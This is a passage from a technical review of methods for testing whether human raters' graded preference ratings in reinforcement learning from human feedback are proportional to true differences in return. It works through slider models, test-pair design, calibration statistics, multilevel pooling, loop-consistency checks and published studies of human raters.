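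Differences in return are easier to anchor because zero already has a fixed meaning. A rater like Chloe, whose ratings are proportional but half the agreed size, needs only one more anchor. If she learns that a difference of 20 points should get +10, she can double all her ratings. Ben, who exaggerates small differences, could match both anchors and still misjudge the differences between them. More anchors might correct him, but they would also teach him the skill the study is supposed to measure. Researchers who want to know how people use a slider without help should therefore leave out anchors and test only whether ratings are proportional to the differences in return. Those who use anchors should exclude the anchor pairs from the results.

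Practice pairs raise the same problem, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* shows a good way to choose them. In one condition, participants learned to judge by partial return, using maps that did not appear in the main task. After each practice answer, they read why one segment was better, whether or not they were right. The practice pairs included some with equal partial returns, some where partial return and regret favoured different segments, and some where both favoured the same one.

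For graded ratings, practice should also include the largest differences in the study. Gaudreau and colleagues note that over many trials, people may adjust their standards to the items they have seen, repeat earlier answers to stay consistent, or settle on a few favourite numbers. A rater who has never seen a difference above 10 points may rate a 10-point difference at the end of the slider, and then cannot show that a later difference is twice as large.

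### A worked design: Wilde and colleagues' slider

The slider method of Wilde and colleagues combines many of these choices with a mathematical model of the rater. The noise-free rater described earlier follows this formula:

rating = ΔG / (α δ), with anything beyond −1 or 1 cut off at the end

where δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available paths, and α, the saturation parameter, is the fraction of δ at which the rater reaches the end of the slider. Suppose δ is 50 points. A rater with α = 0.4 reaches the end at 20 points and gives 0.5 to a difference of 10. A rater with α = 1 gives the same difference 0.2.

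People's answers vary, so the model adds a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the rating, then rounds the result to the nearest step. Wilde and colleagues used steps of 0.1 with people, which gives 21 positions. The same model also covers a plain choice with a tie option, because steps of 1 give only three positions.

The learner estimates α together with the reward weights, which are how much the rater values each feature of a path, because both are unknown. It starts with many possible combinations of reward weights and α. After each answer, it gives more probability to the combinations that predicted the answer well. Its final estimate is the average of all combinations, weighted by probability. If α were fixed at 0.4 instead, the learner would treat a rater who moves the slider cautiously as one who sees only small differences.

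Wilde and colleagues first tested this on simulated raters of a self-driving car with ten features. They drew 71 sets of reward weights, combined each with four values of α, and set σ to 0.1. They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. Alignment is 1 when the proportions are exactly right and around 0 for a random guess. When the learner chose each question for its expected information gain, alignment after 20 questions was 0.77 with choices and 0.86 with the slider. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90.) With random questions, it was 0.64 with choices and 0.75 with the slider. The practical benefit was smaller, because information gain already led to paths that earned 97% of the best possible reward with choices, compared with 100% with the slider. The simulated raters followed the model that the learner assumed, so the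 results apply to people only if people behave in roughly the same way.

Two studies with people followed, with 18 and 14 participants. Each participant trained a robot to bring a drink, answering ten questions in each format being compared. The researchers then checked how well the learned rewards predicted the participant's slider answers to ten other pairs, scoring the predictions by log-likelihood, where higher is better:

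| Study and question selection | Choices | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| 18 people, random questions | −51.2 | −36.2 |
| 14 people, information gain | −46.0 | −28.8 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). The slider still did better when Wilde and colleagues re-analysed the first study with a test set of three slider answers and three choices. They did this in case slider answers might predict other slider answers merely because people have consistent slider habits. But participants were no more satisfied with the paths the robot learned from the slider than with those it learned from choices. Participants also found the slider harder to use, rating its ease at 3.8 and 3.6 out of 5 in the two studies, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for choices.

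These studies did not test calibration. Participants followed their own taste, so there was no reference return, and according to the appendix, alignment can't be calculated for people because their true weights are unknown. Successfully predicting a person's other answers shows that the answers are consistent with one another. Participants had also stated their preference on each factor in a form beforehand, which the researchers included to encourage consistency.

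The noise level, σ, is another reason for caution. To choose it for the human studies, Wilde and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 in a pilot with three people. The value that best predicted held-out answers was 0.35, or 3.5 points on a slider from −10 to +10, whereas the main simulations had assumed 0.1. They concluded that their model of the rater may be inaccurate. A large σ could mean that people are this inconsistent, that they care about something missing from the list of features, or that their ratings follow a curve, because the model treats any departure from a straight line as noise.

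If people are that inconsistent, finer rating steps reduce the error very little. Rounding to steps of 0.1 would increase the total error from 0.350 to 0.351, and using seven equally spaced positions would increase it only to about 0.363. Researchers would learn more by showing some pairs twice, which measures inconsistency directly.

### Graded labels from a formula

In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) trained simulated robots on graded labels between 0 and 1. The paper refers to human inputs, but its method section describes a "synthetic oracle", a formula that calculates each label from the simulator's reward. In a walking task, agents trained on these labels earned about 1,000 more reward than agents trained on plain choices, but this result provides no evidence about how people rate.

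The formula doesn't measure differences in return either. It puts returns on a scale from 0 to 1, after cutting off the highest and lowest tenth, and uses only the better segment's return. If the left segment is better, the label is 0.5 plus half its scaled return. A pair with returns of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore gets 0.95, while a pair with 0.5 and 0 gets only 0.75, even though its difference is larger. A human rater could make the same mistake by rating how good the better segment is instead of how much better it is, and a well-chosen set of pairs would reveal this.

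### Choosing and repeating the pairs

Random pairs make a poor test. If most segments show ordinary driving, most random pairs will have differences near zero, with a few catastrophes and not much in between. The questions that a learning algorithm selects are also unsuitable, because they depend on the rater's earlier answers. Each rater then sees a different test. It is better to fix one set in advance and spread its differences evenly over the slider. For the delivery example, with a slider that reaches +10 at 20 points of return, a set of 48 questions could look like this:

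| Size of the true difference | Questions | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | whether the rater answers zero |
| 1–4 | 6 | near-ties, where small differences are easy to exaggerate |
| 5–8 | 6 | proportions |
| 9–12 | 6 | proportions |
| 13–16 | 6 | proportions |
| 17–20 | 6 | whether ratings level off too early |
| above 20 | 4 | whether the rater uses the end of the slider |
| repeats from the rows above | 10 | consistency and bias towards one side |

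Participants in Knox and colleagues' delivery game answered about as many questions. With noise of 3.5 points, the average of six ratings has a standard error of about 1.4. That is precise enough to notice that Ben gives +5 where +1 would be right, but detecting a slight curve in one person's ratings would take several times as many pairs.

A set of pairs with only large differences in return makes the worst rater look as good as the best. Suppose every difference is either +20 or −20. Ana, whose ratings in the earlier table vary without regard to the size of the difference, answers +4 or −4. Ben answers +9 or −9, Chloe +5 or −5, and Dev +10 or −10. Each rater's answers correlate perfectly with the true differences, because any two points lie on a straight line.

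The same thing happens with direction. Suppose one rater's impression of a difference is typically off by 1 point of return and another's by 5, with normally distributed errors. On pairs that differ by 10 points, the first rater chooses the better segment over 99% of the time and the second about 98%. On pairs that differ by 2 points, the first chooses it 98% of the time and the second 66%.

Researchers can also make a set too easy by filtering it after collecting the answers. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and then dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88. This filtering may be sensible for clean training data, but in a calibration study it would remove many of the pairs that show how raters handle small or confusing differences.

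Repeated pairs should appear far apart and with the sides swapped. Kreutzer and colleagues divided their questions into five blocks and never repeated a pair within a block. Swapping the sides lets the repeats measure both position bias and inconsistency. A consistent rater with no bias who first answers +5 should answer −5 after the swap, so the two ratings add up to zero. If the sums average +2 over many pairs, the rater favours the first position by about one point, and the spread of the sums around that average shows how inconsistent the rater is. Without swaps, position bias can be impossible to identify. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, but could not tell whether this was because of position or because stronger models had written more of the second answers.

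The last step is to look for features that would let a rater get the right answers for the wrong reason. Kreutzer and colleagues chose translations that differed greatly in quality but little in length, so that nobody could succeed by preferring the longer one, though such large gaps in quality would not suit a calibration study. In the delivery example, if every large difference involves hitting a pedestrian, a rater who answers ±10 whenever one is hit, and something small otherwise, will look well calibrated. Some large differences should therefore come from extra parcels, and in some pairs both vehicles should hit a pedestrian, so that they differ only by a parcel or a pothole. Pairs of two excellent segments with a small gap, and of two bad ones with a large gap, would expose a rater who judges how good the better segment is instead of the difference between the two.

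## Calculating how well a rater is calibrated

For each question, a calibration study produces the true difference in return, ΔG, and a rating. Researchers should analyse these one rater at a time, because a group's average rating can increase with ΔG even when each person's ratings show only which segment they prefer. Suppose ten raters answer only +5 or −5. On a pair where ΔG is 1, six of them choose the better segment, and on a pair where ΔG is 8, all ten do. The average rating rises from +1 to +5, although no rater reported how large the difference was.

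The first step is to plot each rater's ratings against ΔG. The four imaginary raters below saw the same eight pairs and used a slider from −10 to +10, where one point stands for one point of return.

| ΔG | −8 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | −8 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rater B | −10 | −10 | −8 | −5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Rater C | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
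| Rater D | −8 | −4 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

On a plot, A's ratings form a diagonal line. B's ratings rise steeply near zero and then flatten, which is saturation. C's ratings form two flat steps. D's ratings match A's except on the two closest pairs, where D prefers the worse segment.

### Direction, order and slope

Several statistics summarize such a plot. Sign accuracy is the share of pairs on which the rater prefers the segment with the higher return. Pairs with equal returns need a separate count, and researchers should say how they treat a rating of zero when the returns do differ. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and it equals 1 when they all lie on a rising line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how consistently ratings rise with ΔG. Fitting a straight line by least squares gives a slope,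 in rating points per point of return, and an intercept, the predicted rating when ΔG is zero.

| Statistic | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Slope | 1 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Intercept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation of absolute sizes | 1 | 0.79 | undefined | 1 |

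Sign accuracy can't distinguish A, B and C. It also gives a mistake on a near-tie the same weight as a mistake about a catastrophe, so researchers should report it separately for each range of ΔG. For example, D gets every pair with a difference of 2 or more right but gets the two closest pairs wrong.

The Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness. D's correlation is 0.98, higher than B's, although D gets the direction wrong on a quarter of the pairs. The two pairs with a difference of 8 contribute three quarters of the total squared difference, so mistakes on the closest pairs barely affect the correlation.

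More seriously, C's correlation of 0.81 would usually count as strong, yet C's ratings contain no information about size. The correlation is high because correct signs alone put half the points at the lower left of the plot and half at the upper right. On a balanced set like this one, the correlation for a rater who reports only direction equals the average size of ΔG divided by its root mean square, here 3.75 / 4.61, or 0.81. If the differences were spread evenly from zero to some maximum in both directions, it would be 0.87. Researchers who report a signed correlation should print this direction-only figure beside it, because B's 0.90 is much less impressive when compared with 0.81.

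The slope can also be misleading. C's slope of 0.88 is closer to the ideal of 1 than B's 1.66, but C's ratings are five times too large when the difference is 1 and too small when it is 8. A single slope describes a rater well only if the plot is roughly straight. The intercept is mainly useful for detecting position bias. If A added 2 points to every rating in favour of whichever segment came first, the intercept would be 2, while the slope and both correlations would stay at 1.

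### Correlating the sizes alone

The last row of the table shows the correlation calculated without the signs. C's value is undefined because C's ratings are all the same size, and B's falls to 0.79. Correlating the ranks of the sizes instead would directly test whether larger differences get larger ratings, and would give B 0.95.

Kaufmann and colleagues introduced this statistic in *ResponseRank* as the Pearson Distance Correlation, or PDC. They designed it to test whether a reward model has learned the sizes of differences as well as their directions:

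PDC = correlation of |u(X) − u(X′)| with |û(X) − û(X′)|

Here u is the true utility (in this case the return), û is the model's estimate, and X and X′ are two items drawn independently from the data. Multiplying either utility by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the PDC. The PDC is 0 if the predicted sizes are unrelated to the true ones and 1 if they are perfectly proportional. It doesn't depend on direction, so D scores 1 despite two reversed preferences. Researchers therefore need to report sign accuracy with it.

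Kaufmann and colleagues checked these properties on 1,000 simulated items. They started from perfect predictions, then reversed the direction of some and shuffled the sizes of others. Reversals left the PDC at its maximum, while shuffling all the sizes lowered it to about zero. A calibration error based on choice probabilities got worse in both cases and also changed when the researchers doubled the utilities.

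Researchers can calculate the same correlation for a rater by putting the absolute rating in place of the model's predicted difference. One difficulty even disappears. Real datasets seldom contain true utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest approximating them with a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the data, whereas a study that teaches participants a reward function has the true differences already. But raters differ from reward models in ways that affect the result:

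- **Position bias.** A reward model gives each segment one score, so a constant added to every score cancels when it subtracts. A constant added to every rating doesn't. If A added 2 points to each rating, the correlation of sizes would fall from 1 to 0.80, about the same as B's. Researchers should estimate this bias from swapped pairs and subtract it first.
- **Noise.** A trained reward model normally gives the same answer every time, but a person doesn't. Removing the signs turns random errors around zero into apparent sizes. With normally distributed noise of 3.5 points, the level Wilde and colleagues estimated in their pilot, a rater whose average is exactly right would give pairs with no difference an average absolute rating of 2.8. Pairs with a difference of 8 would still average about 8.0, so the rater would seem to exaggerate only small differences. Averaging repeated ratings before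 removing the signs reduces this effect.
- **A constant added to every size.** A rater who answers 4, 5, 7 and 11 for differences of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a correlation of 1, because the points lie on a straight line. Yet a difference eight times as large gets a rating less than three times as large. A reward model could not do this across three or more segments with different returns, because its differences have to add up.
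- **The choice of pairs.** The definition assumes random pairs, while a calibration study picks pairs to cover the range. The value then describes the rater on that set, and only raters who saw the same set can be compared.

To handle noise better, researchers can reorder each pair so that the truly better segment comes first, reversing the rating's sign if the order changes, and then correlate the ratings with the size of ΔG. Ratings that favor the worse segment stay negative, and random errors still average out. With this method, A scores 1, B scores 0.79 and D scores 0.98, while C's score is still undefined.

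### Fitting a monotone curve

Unlike a correlation, a monotone curve shows where a rater's scale bends. It requires only the assumption that the average rating never falls as ΔG rises. The standard method for fitting the curve is isotonic regression. Researchers sort the pairs by ΔG, and wherever a rating is higher than the next one, they replace both with their average. They repeat this until the sequence never falls. D's ratings of +1 and −1 on the two closest pairs are in the wrong order, so both become 0, and the curve has a short flat stretch in the middle. B's and C's ratings never fall, so their curves pass through every point.

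This curve estimates the response function, the average rating for each true difference. A learner that receives a +8 needs to know the average true difference among pairs rated +8. Noise makes this different from the true difference at which the average rating is +8. If a rater's average is exactly right but individual ratings have noise of 3.5 points, then over many ratings of these eight pairs, the best straight line for predicting ΔG from the rating has a slope of 0.63, so a +8 predicts a difference of only about 5. This happens because very high ratings are more likely to contain an upward error, not because the rater is exaggerating. The slope would change if the true differences in the study's pairs were more or less spread out.

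Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, developed a way to divide up prediction errors that suits this second use. They were studying forecasts such as predicted population sizes, but a rating on a common scale can also be treated as a forecast of ΔG. The method first replaces each rating with the average ΔG of pairs that got that rating, pooling neighbours as before to keep the values in order. It then compares errors before and after this recalibration:

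mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the error that recalibration removes. Uncertainty is the error from giving every pair the average ΔG. For these eight pairs, the average is zero and the uncertainty is 21.25. Discrimination is the uncertainty minus the error of the recalibrated ratings.

| Rater | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Error left after recalibration |
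|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 21.25 | 0 |
| B | 23 | 21 | 19.25 | 2 |
| C | 8.75 | 1.56 | 14.06 | 7.19 |
| D | 1 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.25 |

B has the largest raw error of the four, larger than that of someone who always answers zero. But almost all of B's error is a regular distortion that can be corrected with a curve. Each of B's ratings then identifies the exact difference, except that B gives differences of 4 and 8 the same rating. C's raw error is much smaller, but most of it remains after recalibration because C's ratings don't show how large the differences are. A project that could correct its raters' scales would do better to hire B than C.

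Gneiting and Resin also separate out the part of miscalibration that comes from a constant error. If A added 2 points to every rating, the mean squared error would be 4, all of it from that constant error. They suggest taking the square root of miscalibration to express it in the original units, which gives 4.6 points for B and 1.25 points for C.

These figures assume that raters use the agreed scale. Chloe, the earlier rater whose ratings were proportional but half the agreed size, would appear miscalibrated until her ratings were multiplied by two. To test only whether ratings are proportional, researchers can first rescale each person's ratings by the best single multiplier. The curve also needs plenty of data, because with only one rating at each difference it follows random errors, and even a perfectly calibrated but noisy rater will show some miscalibration.

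### Separating steady distortion from noise

Repeating pairs shows how much of a rater's error is random. When the repeat swaps the two segments, the average sum of the two ratings shows position bias, and half the variance of the sums is the noise variance. If five repeated pairs give sums of +3, −5, +4, 0 and −2, the average is zero, so there is no sign of position bias. The variance of the sums is 13.5, so the noise variance is 6.75 and its square root, the noise, is about 2.6 points.

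Ratings may scatter around the fitted curve by more than this. If the scatter is 4 points and the noise is 2.6, the remaining error is √(16 − 6.75), or about 3 points. It comes from particular pairs that the rater misjudges the same way each time, perhaps because they overlook potholes or value a parcel too highly. A rater's error therefore includes error that depends on the size of ΔG, error specific to particular pairs, and random error. Rescaling removes the first and averaging repeated answers reduces the random error, but neither corrects the errors about particular pairs. Asking D about the two closest pairs again would show whether the reversed preferences were slips or a stable misunderstanding.

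Published repeat tests rarely include the data this calculation needs. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better" and in 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better". A simple 95% interval for the difference between those rates runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points, so the test is too small to establish that stronger ratings are more stable. The repeat test also recorded only which answer participants preferred, not how strongly they preferred it.

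*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how often annotators repeated their exact rating. They rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. These ratings measured similarity, not preference, and a count of exact matches doesn't show how far the other ratings moved. The count also favors coarse answers, since C would match every time.

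Low noise doesn't show that a rater is calibrated. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The annotator's ratings are stable, but they don't measure what the researchers intended.

Removing noisy raters can also change the average rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators from datasets of human ratings, the majority judgment of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators in that data leaned in a particular direction, which is another reason to report results both before and after exclusions.

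### Putting intervals on the results

All these statistics are estimates from a limited number of pairs, and resampling measures their uncertainty. For one rater, a program draws pairs at random from that rater's set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, so some pairs can repeat and others can be left out. The program recalculates every statistic, does this several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of each statistic's results. D's sign accuracy of 75% on eight pairs has a range of 37.5% to 100%.

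Resampling can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score, because every resample of A's answers is also 100% correct. A Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, can be used instead, and gives 68% to 100% for eight correct answers out of eight. The noise estimate is also imprecise. With ten repeated pairs and normally distributed errors, an estimate of 3.5 points has a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 6.4.

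The program should keep related answers together when it resamples. Both ratings of a repeated pair should be included or left out together, and for claims about people in general, the program should draw whole raters. In an audit of chatbot comparisons where several records could share a prompt, Khorasani and colleagues resampled whole prompts and got an interval of 2.98 to 4.32 percentage points for the gap in agreement between strong and weak ratings.

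*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of band for calibration curves. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and shows where the true curve may lie. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows how far the fitted curve could stray by chance if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Researchers need the consistency band to test whether a rater is calibrated, and they can make it by simulating a rater whose ratings are correct on average and have the measured amount of noise. Both bands assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which may not hold if people tire or change their standards during a session. Noise also tends to shrink near the ends of a slider because answers cannot go past them. The simulation should include that limit.

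### When the ratings are probabilities

Some studies ask raters how likely it is that the first segment is better. As in forecasting, these raters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the first segment is better and 0 if it isn't. Expected calibration error groups the answers into bins, such as 70–80%, and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bins.

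These scores make no sense for ratings of size. Suppose a researcher converts the slider ratings to probabilities, with −10 as 0%, zero as 50% and +10 as 100%. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.12 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.14 for D. A rates every difference perfectly but does worse than B and C, because a rating of +1 becomes a probability of only 55%, which the formula penalizes heavily even when the direction is right. Someone who always answered +10 or −10 in the right direction would get a perfect score.

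Even for real probabilities, expected calibration error should not be the only measure used. *Judging with Confidence* trained language models to predict how a simulated population would vote between two chatbot answers. For one model, simply rescaling its confidence gave a slightly lower calibration error than training it on a Brier-based reward (0.083 vs. 0.088). But the trained model had a better Brier score (0.095 vs. 0.122) and agreed with the majority more often (87% vs. 81%). The judges were models and another model supplied the votes, so the result illustrates how the two measures differ but isn't evidence about people.

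Binning can also make the result depend on the number of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and found that using 9, 10 or 11 bins gave drastically different plots. A single rater usually answers fewer than 86 questions. Removing the bins doesn't help if every stated probability is different, because each answer is then compared with a single outcome. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the entire Brier score then counts as miscalibration, and that isotonic regression avoids this problem.

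### Pooling raters in a multilevel model

Few raters answer enough questions to pin down their own scale. Fitting one line to everybody's ratings isn't a solution. As *PEBS* (2026) notes about scores from 0 to 100, some people compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline, so one common line may describe nobody. A multilevel model gives each rater a separate line but assumes that the lines come from a common population:

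rating = aᵢ + bᵢ ΔG + error, with standard deviation σᵢ

For rater i, a is the position bias, b is the slope and σ measures the scatter around the line. The model estimates these values for each rater, along with the average and spread of each across the group. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters* (2024) similarly separates a rater's systematic bias from their reliability, but also has to estimate the true scores. Estimation is easier in a calibration study because ΔG is already known.

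Pooling moves uncertain estimates towards the group's average. The weight on a rater's own slope is τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of true slopes across raters and s is the standard error of the rater's slope. Suppose the average slope is 1, τ is 0.3, and a rater with noise of 3.5 points has a slope of 1.66 on the eight pairs. The standard error is 0.27, so the weight is about 0.56 and the pooled estimate is 1.37. With 48 pairs spread in the same way, the weight would be 0.88 and the estimate 1.58.

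*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains why sharing information helps in a related problem, correcting the scores of language-model judges. Five reference examples for a scoring criterion barely constrain the slope, but adding information from other criteria makes the estimate usable. The paper also treats a slope that is probably below about 0.3 as a sign that the judge's scores barely follow human ones and that correction can't fix them. Researchers could apply the same rule to people, although the threshold would depend on the rating scale.

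In the strongest form of calibration, a +5 means the same from everyone, so the spread of slopes must be close to zero and the average slope must equal the agreed value. The model can make unusual raters look more typical than they are, so researchers should also publish the separate estimates. A straight-line model would also treat B's saturation and C's steps as noise. To check for this, researchers can model the size of the rating as proportional to |ΔG| raised to a power that varies between raters. A power of 1 means proportional ratings and one below 1 means compression, but a hard limit like B's needs a separate saturation point.

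### A check that needs no reference return

As noted earlier, ratings that are proportional to differences on some scale must add up across any three segments. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, express this as a loop:

r₁₂ + r₂₃ + r₃₁ = 0

where r₃₁ is the rating of segment 3 against segment 1. They call the sum the curl, after a similar quantity in vector calculus.

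Suppose the segments have returns of 8, 4 and 0, and the rater's answers are the square roots of the differences. The two gaps of 4 each get a rating of 2, and the gap of 8 gets 2.83. The loop sum is 2 + 2 − 2.83 = 1.17 instead of zero, so the check detects the compression without using the returns. It also flags rater C, who would answer +5 to all three comparisons, giving a loop sum of 5. Plain choices coded as +1 and −1 can never pass, because three such numbers cannot add up to zero. Those choices can only show whether the rater's preferences are circular.

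A single triangle is unreliable because its loop sum combines three random errors. If each rating has noise of 3.5 points, the sum has a standard deviation of about 6.1. If a rater with the same square-root habit used more of the slider and answered +6, +6 and +8.5, the average loop sum would be 3.5, and researchers would need about 12 separate triangles for that average to reach twice its standard error. They should also swap the positions of some pairs, because a constant bias towards the first segment makes the loop sum nonzero even if the ratings are otherwise perfect. Researchers can't use triangles that go past the end of the slider. For example, if two gaps are +7 each on the agreed scale, the total should be +14, but even a perfect rater can only answer +10.

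For larger sets, Jiang and colleagues give each segment one score, chosen so that the differences between scores match all the ratings as closely as possible. The remaining squared error measures how inconsistent the ratings are. In the square-root example, the best scores imply ratings of 1.61, 1.61 and 3.22, so each actual rating is off by 0.39. This method also detects inconsistencies that can't be found by checking triangles. For example, if a rater compares six segments only with their neighbours in a ring and rates each one a point better than the next, the preferences are circular even though there are no triangles to check.

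Passing the check doesn't show that the ratings follow the intended return. A rater who judges by regret can pass, because each segment has one regret, just as it has one partial return. Participants in Knox and colleagues' delivery game seemed to judge partly this way. A rater who halves every rating can also pass. A careful rater, meanwhile, can fail. Jiang and colleagues point out that a person who judges by several criteria can have circular preferences, for example by judging one pair on speed and another on safety. No single return function could then reproduce all of that person's ratings.

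## What studies of human raters have found

Nobody seems to have published a plot of individual people's graded preference ratings against known differences in return. Knox and colleagues knew the returns in their delivery game but asked only for ungraded choices, while Wilde and colleagues collected slider ratings but had no reference return to compare them with. In the closest available study, people rated robot clips one at a time and the researchers recorded each clip's return. Studies of ungraded choices also show when people tend to pick the wrong segment, and a few sets of graded comparisons show how people use a scale, but not how accurately they use it.

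### Ratings of single clips

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots. Reacher is an arm that has to move its tip to a red target and keep it there. Hopper is a single leg that has to hop forward without falling over. Seven people rated Reacher, nearly all giving 159 ratings each, and six rated Hopper, most giving about 115 each. Each Reacher clip showed a whole episode of 50 steps. The researchers had found 50 steps too short to judge Hopper, so its clips lasted up to 200 steps, ending early if the robot fell.

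Participants chose their own rating scale, which needed at least two levels. If they had already given the lowest rating and then saw something worse, they could add a lower one. They could also replay clips and skip any they were unsure about. The instructions ranked behaviours from worst to best. For Hopper, the order was falling over at once, standing briefly before falling, a single hop, and several hops in a row. The instructions did not include the reward formula or how much better each behaviour was than the one before, so the study is a better test of whether ratings put behaviours in the right order than of whether they reflect the size of the differences in return.

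The researchers plotted how often each participant used each rating and how returns varied among the clips given that rating. Participants used between 4 and 12 different ratings, with an average of 6.2 for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper, and some gave a particular rating to only one clip. They also frequently gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The paper does not report the correlation between ratings and returns for any participant, so the size of this scatter is unclear. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing, unlike most paid raters.

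A later paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gives a way to measure how differently these people used their scales. It turned each person's ratings into pairs and dropped the ties, which are pairs with equal ratings. A set of 159 ratings makes 12,561 pairs. One Reacher participant had 11,181 left, so 11% of that person's pairs were ties. Another had 9,195 left, so 27% were ties. The range for Hopper was the same. Someone who spread clips evenly over nine ratings would produce 11% ties, and someone who spread them over four would produce about 25%. If a project subtracted single ratings to estimate differences, it would record "no difference" more than twice as often for some people as for others.

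Kharyal and colleagues interpret the scatter as a sign that people care about things the simulator's reward leaves out. This is plausible, since the instructions told participants to prefer slow, controlled movements in Reacher and gave no formula for weighing speed against distance from the target. But people may also have rated inconsistently, or changed their standards during the session, which the adjustable scale allowed. Repeat ratings of some clips would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper does not describe any.

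*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) provides some evidence of inconsistency in a different kind of feedback. In the study, 50 people gave continuous feedback while watching an agent play bowling, search for treasure or play hide and seek. For each game, the researchers picked eight stretches of behaviour and matched each with the most similar stretch at least 100 time steps away. The matched stretches looked nearly identical but received very different feedback. These are illustrations, and the researchers don't report how often such large differences occurred. People giving live feedback may also react late or respond to what the agent did just before, problems that shouldn't affect someone who can replay a clip before rating it.

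Kharyal and colleagues also trained Reacher agents on the human ratings, using a method that relies only on the order of the ratings. These agents did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, but this does not necessarily mean that people were almost as accurate as the simulator. The training method was probably the main limit on performance, and could have hidden large differences in the quality of the ratings. The clips that people rated had an average return of −13.3, while the agents trained on human ratings finished with an average of −27.7. In a separate experiment, agents trained on simulated ratings finished at −19.9, so even ratings calculated from the true returns did not produce an agent as good as the average clip.

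### What single ratings reveal about differences

Subtracting one clip's rating from another's gives an estimate of the difference between them, but it can be badly wrong even if the person ranks every clip correctly. Suppose a Hopper rater follows the instructions and uses four ratings:

| Behaviour | Rating | Imaginary return |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at once | 0 | 20 |
| Stands briefly, then falls | 1 | 100 |
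| Hops once | 2 | 250 |
| Hops repeatedly | 3 | 700 |

Subtracting the ratings gives a difference of 1 both between falling and standing, where the returns differ by 80, and between one hop and many, where they differ by 450. Two clips of repeated hopping with returns of 600 and 800 both get a 3, so subtraction misses the difference of 200. If this person saw the clips side by side and had to say how much better one was, the answers might be much closer to proportional to the differences in return, but the single ratings can't show whether they would be.

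Single ratings may also make people look less consistent than they would in direct comparisons. If a rater becomes stricter over an hour, two equally good clips at the start and end of the session will get different ratings. Showing both clips together avoids this because the rater applies the same standard to each. But single ratings hide contradictions that direct comparisons can reveal. The rating difference between clips A and C always equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so subtracted ratings pass the loop check described earlier even if the same person's direct comparisons would fail it.

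The variation in how people use numbers probably carries over to comparison ratings. Someone who needs only four levels for single clips is unlikely to use all 21 positions on a comparison slider. A fixed slider would at least give everyone the same endpoints, which Kharyal and colleagues deliberately did not do. Their published data include every rating along with the clip's return, so other researchers could calculate each participant's rank correlation and fit a monotone curve without recruiting anyone. Returns in Hopper run from about 6 to 826, a wide enough range to show where the slope of each person's curve changes.

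### A crowd compared with the simulator

The largest comparison of human labels with known returns, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), used plain choices. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. For each task, one agent learned from people's choices, another from choices calculated from the simulator's reward, and a third directly from that reward.

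In each of ten rounds of feedback, the researchers sent 200 pairs of clips per task to an online crowd, and 50 people judged each pair. People read a description of the task and chose the first clip, the second, "both equally" or "cannot tell". The researchers used the majority answer as the label and discarded pairs whose majority answer was "cannot tell", at most 27 in any round. They used 100 of the remaining pairs to update the reward model. In all, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. The simulated labeller always chose the clip with the higher return, however small the difference.

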